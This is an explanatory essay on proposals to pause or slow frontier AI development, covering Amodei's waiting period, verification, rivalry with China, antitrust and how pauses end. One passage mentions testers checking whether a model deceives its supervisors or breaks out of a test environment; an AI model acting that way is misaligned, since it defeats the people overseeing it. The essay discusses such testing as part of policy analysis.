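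Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would lengthen a 30-day cycle by less than half. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between this wait and the 60 days or more that Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure on AI companies. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait. But if a company whose chief executive favours a longer wait adopts only 14 days by itself, voluntary waits will probably stay short.

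### What would anyone learn?

In 60 to 90 days, testers could check whether a model deceives its supervisors, breaks out of a test environment or helps with dangerous biology. They could not learn how millions of people would use the model until after its release.

Developers could also use a pause to fix problems in their own systems. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

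A 90-day wait mainly gives testers time. It is too short for Congress to write a statute, and legislators would learn little from it unless the law made evaluators report to them. Some precautions people hope to take would need years. The Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions better security around biology laboratories and better alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Repeated waits would leave more time for both, but would help only if someone funded and did the work.

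If a wait ended before the tests did, the company could start using the model unless testers used their separate power to block it. A slow agency might then have to choose between blocking a model without good evidence and letting it go ahead before testing is finished. A law could let the agency extend the wait by 30 days if it published findings, as Medina would have had to do before renewing its halt.

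### Rivals abroad

The most common objection is that China would keep going. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each 90-day wait delayed a model by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four a twelve-month one.

Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on exports to China and an attempt to reach an agreement with the Chinese government. The lead also depends on security, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once. Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its weights better, so a short pause could preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

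These replies work less well if the lead shrinks to a few weeks. American developers could then lose it during a single wait, and only a deal that also slowed Chinese developers would prevent that. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but this would not limit anyone's training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless argues that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. The United States could at least find out whether its inspectors can enforce a wait before asking another country to accept one.

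### Checking whether a company is waiting

A company can use a new model inside its own offices without outsiders noticing, whereas anyone in Medina could see a new phone tower. Evaluators with employee-like access could read the records of the model's work, but they would also have to judge the purpose of that work. Anthropic's own wait allows safety and security research, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at building its successor.

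Someone also has to decide when a model is "significantly more capable". A commenter quoted in TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* said they had "no idea" how to measure the speed limit. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text. Under any measure, companies would be tempted to train a series of models that each improved by slightly less than the threshold. A law could prevent this by requiring that every model be compared with the last one that went through the waiting period.

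Training and research are the activities most closely connected to the danger, but they are also the hardest to observe. A halt on data centre construction would be far easier to check, since inspectors can see a building site from the road.

### Who gains from the rules?

In Medina, the two companies that already had antennas kept serving customers while Sprint waited. Sprint called this discrimination. The judge disagreed, because the town would apply the same rules to new applications from those two companies.

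David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. He says audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would place no requirements on most makers of those small models. The wait would also hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could catch up in the meantime. Sacks has a stronger argument about the audits and evaluators, because a challenger would have to pay for them just as it reached the frontier, and a later Congress or regulator could extend them to smaller developers.

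Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators could adopt Amodei's idea of a waiting period but let independent experts decide its length, set the threshold and choose the evaluators.

### Is it legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, so an agreement to improve their products more slowly could be illegal. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. In September, Sacks told the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence but opposed a waiver that would let them "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Without a waiver, the agreement he suggested could break antitrust law.

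On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for an AI slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The subscribers will probably need more than those public statements, because American courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement and generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. The suit could still discourage private talks about how long to wait or which models to hold back. Earlier that month, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws had urged developers to hold such talks (New York State Assembly, 2026).

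A statute would avoid most of this antitrust problem, because a company that is legally required to wait does not need an agreement with its competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share safety findings, but it would not require any of them to wait.

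### How would a pause end?

Critics of a pause fear it would become permanent, as the ban on internet access taxes did. The risk depends on what has to happen before the activity can resume.

| Measure | What stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina's halt | New antenna permits | Existing service and work on applications | After six months, unless the town renews it |
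| Amodei's wait | Using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Work with older models, and safety research | After 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deploying models whose safety has fallen behind | Work on models below the threshold | When safety and security catch up |
| Sanders's data-centre bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Training in existing data centres | When a later law expressly ends it |

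Each waiting period Amodei proposes would end without a vote, though the duty to wait would still apply to the next model. Lawmakers would have to vote to end the halt Sanders proposes, and companies losing money under it might push for a simple repeal instead of the safeguards the bill demands.

The thresholds could stop development the longest, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model far more capable than people is safe. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that predates Amodei's plan, also makes a pause depend on evidence, but developers would stop only when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei's threshold instead requires evidence of safety before anyone continues.

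If nobody can produce that evidence, the threshold becomes an indefinite pause. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome one; VandeHei and Allen report that they want to stop training new models entirely. Amodei opposes a general pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. A law with this threshold should therefore specify who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and whether development stays halted during a dispute.
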